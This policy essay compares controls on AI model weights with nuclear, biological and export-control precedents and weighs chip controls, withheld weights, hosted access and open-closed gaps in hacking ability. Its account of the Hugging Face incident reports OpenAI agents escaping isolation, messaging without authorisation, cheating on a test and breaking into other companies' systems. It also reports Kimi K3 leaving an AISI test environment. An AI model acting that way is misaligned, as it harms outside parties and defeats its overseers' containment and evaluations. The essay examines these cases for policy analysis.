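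Critics argue that the chip chokepoint is failing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers can improve models through better algorithms and more efficient designs, without more powerful chips. It cites DeepSeek, which produced highly competitive open-weight models despite export controls, but accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* mainly argues that controls can delay a competitor but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year.

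Download figures are weak evidence of whether chips are scarce, because a model needs training only once, however many people download it. Comparing models' abilities is more relevant. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models in May 2026. In July they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. These gaps fit the view that chip controls slow Chinese developers, but they don't prove it, since American companies also had a head start and more money.

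Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and the ten-year run on 750 chips would shrink to about five months. Officials could lower the threshold, but they couldn't recall the chips already inside China. Enriching uranium has become cheaper too, but a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium still contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

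If the American government mainly wants to stay ahead of China, this is less of a problem, because American companies can use the better methods too and have more chips to run them on. But if it wants to keep an ability such as breaking into a power company's computers away from hostile groups, its lead doesn't help once those groups can afford that ability. The chip controls therefore have a better chance of preserving an advantage than of keeping a dangerous ability scarce.

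Restricting the machines that make chips could extend the delay. These machines are AI's nearest equivalent to centrifuges, because a country that can build its own advanced chips no longer depends on imports. Just Security accepts that controls on this equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. The controls would also outlast any one generation of chips, but an insider who knows how to build the equipment could weaken them, as Khan did with centrifuges.

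A delay of six to eight months would be disappointing for nuclear policy, but it could be useful in slowing the spread of a model that is good at finding software flaws. If companies that run hospitals and power stations can use such a model first, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers get an equivalent one. Somebody would still have to give those companies access and persuade them to install the repairs.

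## Where AI weights differ from papers, secrets and samples

Instead of trying to keep chips scarce, a government could let developers train dangerous models but forbid them to release the weights. The older regimes seem to support this policy. The argument from precedent, reconstructed from those cases, goes roughly like this:

1. Governments have let people continue dangerous work while restricting who could receive the results.
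2. They could afford to do so because most of the harm came from the results spreading.
3. A dangerous AI model also does most of its harm after its weights have spread.
4. Developers may therefore keep training dangerous models as long as they withhold the weights.

I think the claim about where a model causes harm is the weakest of these. Even if it is true, withholding one model protects people only until somebody else releases a similar one.

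### Why officials could leave the work alone

Officials let most nuclear, classified and export-controlled work proceed, and for years they did the same with virology. It is less obvious that they could do so because the harm came from the work's spread.

Virology supports that explanation, since a virus can escape before anyone publishes anything, and the US government eventually restricted the experiments themselves. Nuclear research supports it less well. Officials could tolerate private research on bomb design because they controlled the uranium and plutonium, but the few chips needed to run a downloaded model are much less tightly controlled.

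Other regimes lasted for reasons that had little to do with whether the harm came from the work or from its spread. Cleared companies did secret work that the government had ordered, and most exporters did not want to give valuable technology away. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same commercial reason as those exporters to keep their best weights private, but a company that attracts users by publishing its models does not. The precedents are therefore weak evidence that governments can safely ignore the work whenever most of the harm comes from spread.

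### The virus is a better comparison than the paper

Model weights, like the H5N1 papers, are information that anyone could put online. But someone who downloads them has the working model, just as someone who receives a vial of Fouchier's virus has the virus itself.

| | Scientific paper | Bomb design | Virus sample | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What else does the recipient need? | A laboratory and the skill to repeat the work | Uranium or plutonium, and a place to build the device | A laboratory in which to grow it | Chips to run the model |
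| Can the recipient make more? | Yes, but only of the text | Yes, but only of the text | Yes, by growing it | Yes, by copying the file |
| Can it hurt outsiders before anyone shares it? | No | No | Yes, if it infects a worker | Yes, if the model acts on other computers |
| Can the owner let people use it without giving it away? | Hardly, because readers remember it | Hardly, for the same reason | Yes, for a few visitors to the laboratory | Yes, for millions of customers |

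American officials had to improvise a way of handling the papers in 2011, but they already had rules for the virus. Federal regulations governed the possession, use and transfer of "select agents", dangerous germs and toxins on an official list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *VS select agents and toxins* (2012) lists highly pathogenic avian influenza virus. An American laboratory had to register before it could hold the virus and needed official approval to send it to another laboratory. The rules did not apply to Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, but they applied in the United States before, during and after the argument over the papers. The eCFR's *VS select agents and toxins* still lists avian influenza virus.

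This was the Agriculture Department's list of threats to animals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to regulate threats to people, took much longer to consider the same viruses. In its October 2012 notice, *Influenza Viruses Containing the Hemagglutinin from the Goose/Guangdong/1/96 Lineage*, CDC asked the public whether H5N1 viruses from this family belonged on the health department's list too. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2015) proposed adding them. The proposal also covered strains that scientists had made transmissible among mammals, which describes Fouchier's virus well. CDC (2017) withdrew the proposal that November.

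The select agent rules weaken the argument from precedent because they apply even to a laboratory that never shares anything. They let dangerous work continue, but only in registered places. A similar rule for weights might require a developer to register its most dangerous models, account for every copy, vet the people who can make copies, and get approval before transferring one. It would also need a better way of deciding what to cover. A rule based on measured abilities would stay current longer than a list of named models. The CDC spent five years considering one family of viruses and listed nothing, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

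Viruses, like model weights, can be copied without anyone noticing, so this risk alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. A thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more, so a complete set of vials doesn't prove that nobody has stolen the virus. Laboratories therefore rely heavily on controlling who gets in, and developers can do the same. A more serious difference is that weights, unlike a virus, can be sent to a million people in an afternoon, so a single failure matters more.

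### Redacted models and hosted ones

A developer that publishes weights gives up the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted model. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often undo that training easily. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models for hacking ability, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

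Some developers now try to remove the dangerous ability itself. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This resembles the redaction that the NSABB wanted for the H5N1 papers, because the developer publishes most of the work without the dangerous part. It may also fail in a similar way, since a skilled user might train the missing ability back into the model, much as a skilled reader might rediscover the missing mutations by experiment. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training was a good compromise but "not perfect". Removing it would at least keep the ability from people who lack the skill or the chips to retrain a model.

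Hosted access lets a developer share the use of a model without sharing its weights. A hospital, for example, can use a hosted model to check its software. A virologist has no equivalent, because a health ministry can't benefit from her list of mutations without learning what they are. (Whether American law treats hosted use as an export is a separate question.) In August 2026, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while it held back the weights, according to Axios.

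The weak point of hosted access is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology. It also suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. If a provider blocks answers about attacks, a rival training on its model's answers has to get that skill somewhere else.

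If this is right, hosted access leaks ordinary abilities faster than dangerous ones, as a government would want. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have spent less effort teaching its model to attack software. The explanation also depends on the provider's filters working, and the American government first became alarmed about Fable 5 because of a report that they didn't work.

### Harm from a model that nobody released

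The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far of harm that withholding weights can't prevent.

OpenAI had relaxed several models' safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws, and had tried to keep them off the internet. Agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, got around the isolation and exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and got into someone's application on Modal, another cloud company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed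 it.

OpenAI allowed an outside inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. The inquiry is useful confirmation, but it was short and covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. By OpenAI's own account, the trouble started earlier and ended later. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during a training run in May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this that month. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

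A supporter of the argument from precedent has two replies to the incident, and both have some force.

The first reply is that OpenAI should have contained its models better. It has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning. Virologists make a similar argument when they ask for safer laboratories instead of a ban. This is a good argument for letting the work continue, but anyone who makes it accepts that restricting release is not enough. A government that relied on better containment would need rules for how developers train and test models, and someone to check that developers followed those rules.

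The other reply is that the attack did far less damage than criminals could have done with the same model. The premise is only that *most* of the harm comes from spread, and one incident at one company doesn't refute that. I find this reply plausible for the models of 2026. It is less convincing for a model with abilities that no earlier one had, because its developer runs it first, often with weaker safeguards than customers would get, and before outsiders have had a chance to prepare.

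OpenAI's case was not isolated. Ding and Anderson write that Anthropic also reported incidents that summer, and that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at AISI, though it didn't try to enter other companies' systems. Moving the most dangerous tests from companies to a government institute would therefore not remove the risk.

After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its own most advanced training runs. The H5N1 researchers had also paused their experiments during the dispute over their papers. In both cases, the people doing the work themselves decided that restricting its results was not enough.

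### Meta's separate rules for release and development

Meta had planned for this possibility in its February 2025 framework, which set one threshold ("high") for holding back a release and another ("critical") for stopping development. The version now in force dates from 8 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous".

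Meta's framework is now more rigorous in some ways. For instance, Meta promises to assess the risks from models that only its own staff use, and to give the authorities a summary where appropriate. But the rule on when to stop development has become less clear. The framework's table of thresholds lets Meta continue developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The explanation below the table is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower, so a company in a hurry would have an obvious reason to prefer the table's wording.

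Meta's security rules are also the wrong way round. Meta promises without qualification to protect the weights of a high-risk model from theft, but it promises to protect those of a critical-risk model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to release should protect it at least as well as one it plans to sell.

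### How long withholding protects anyone

If a developer trains a model that is unusually good at hacking, keeping the weights secure protects people until another developer publishes a model that is just as good. Several estimates from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this takes months, not years. Two of these, from AISI and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, are about hacking specifically.

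| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so they may be slightly closer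 to the closed models than the results suggest. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the attack results are a poor guide to how open or closed models would do against a well-guarded company.

The October estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI built an index of hacking ability from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model can write exploits, so the index doesn't cover everything an attacker needs.

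Z.ai's own results make the gap look smaller, at least for one skill. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on a test of developing exploits. Developers can choose which results to advertise, but Z.ai may have caught up at finding flaws while remaining behind at exploiting them. If so, how many months of protection withholding gives depends on the skill.

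The estimates of general ability are uncertain too. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index in the first months of 2026, but the likely range for a single model is often about 10 points wide. The ranges for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and GPT-5.5, a closed one released three days later, overlap. An average over several models is more reliable than a comparison of two, but a change from three months to four is still weak evidence of a trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed, so the two organisations' figures don't show a common trend.

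Past gaps between closed and open-weight models may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the best open-weight model had reached the level of early 2026, before either jump. Open-weight models could take longer than usual to match the newer closed ones, and each extra month would make withholding weights more valuable.

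The gap depends on both what other developers can build and what they choose to publish. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. If other Chinese companies did the same, open-weight models would fall further behind even if the companies themselves kept up. That would protect hospitals and power stations from criminals who rely on downloaded models, but the companies, and any government that could use their models, would still have the same abilities.

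No developer or government can count on this restraint, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) describes a joint test of the model's hacking abilities by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Neither institute had the power to stop the release. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks during the test, and that Moonshot has since released the weights.

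AISI points out that even a gap of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai used its much shorter delay to warn organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3's weights, Ding and Anderson report.

But repairs can also help attackers. The developers of the web browser Firefox publish the code of a security fix before the corrected version reaches users. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. By then, anyone could download the model. A few months of warning to write repairs therefore help defenders much less if attackers can study those repairs before users install them. Software makers could deliver repairs sooner, or keep the code of a fix private until the update is ready.
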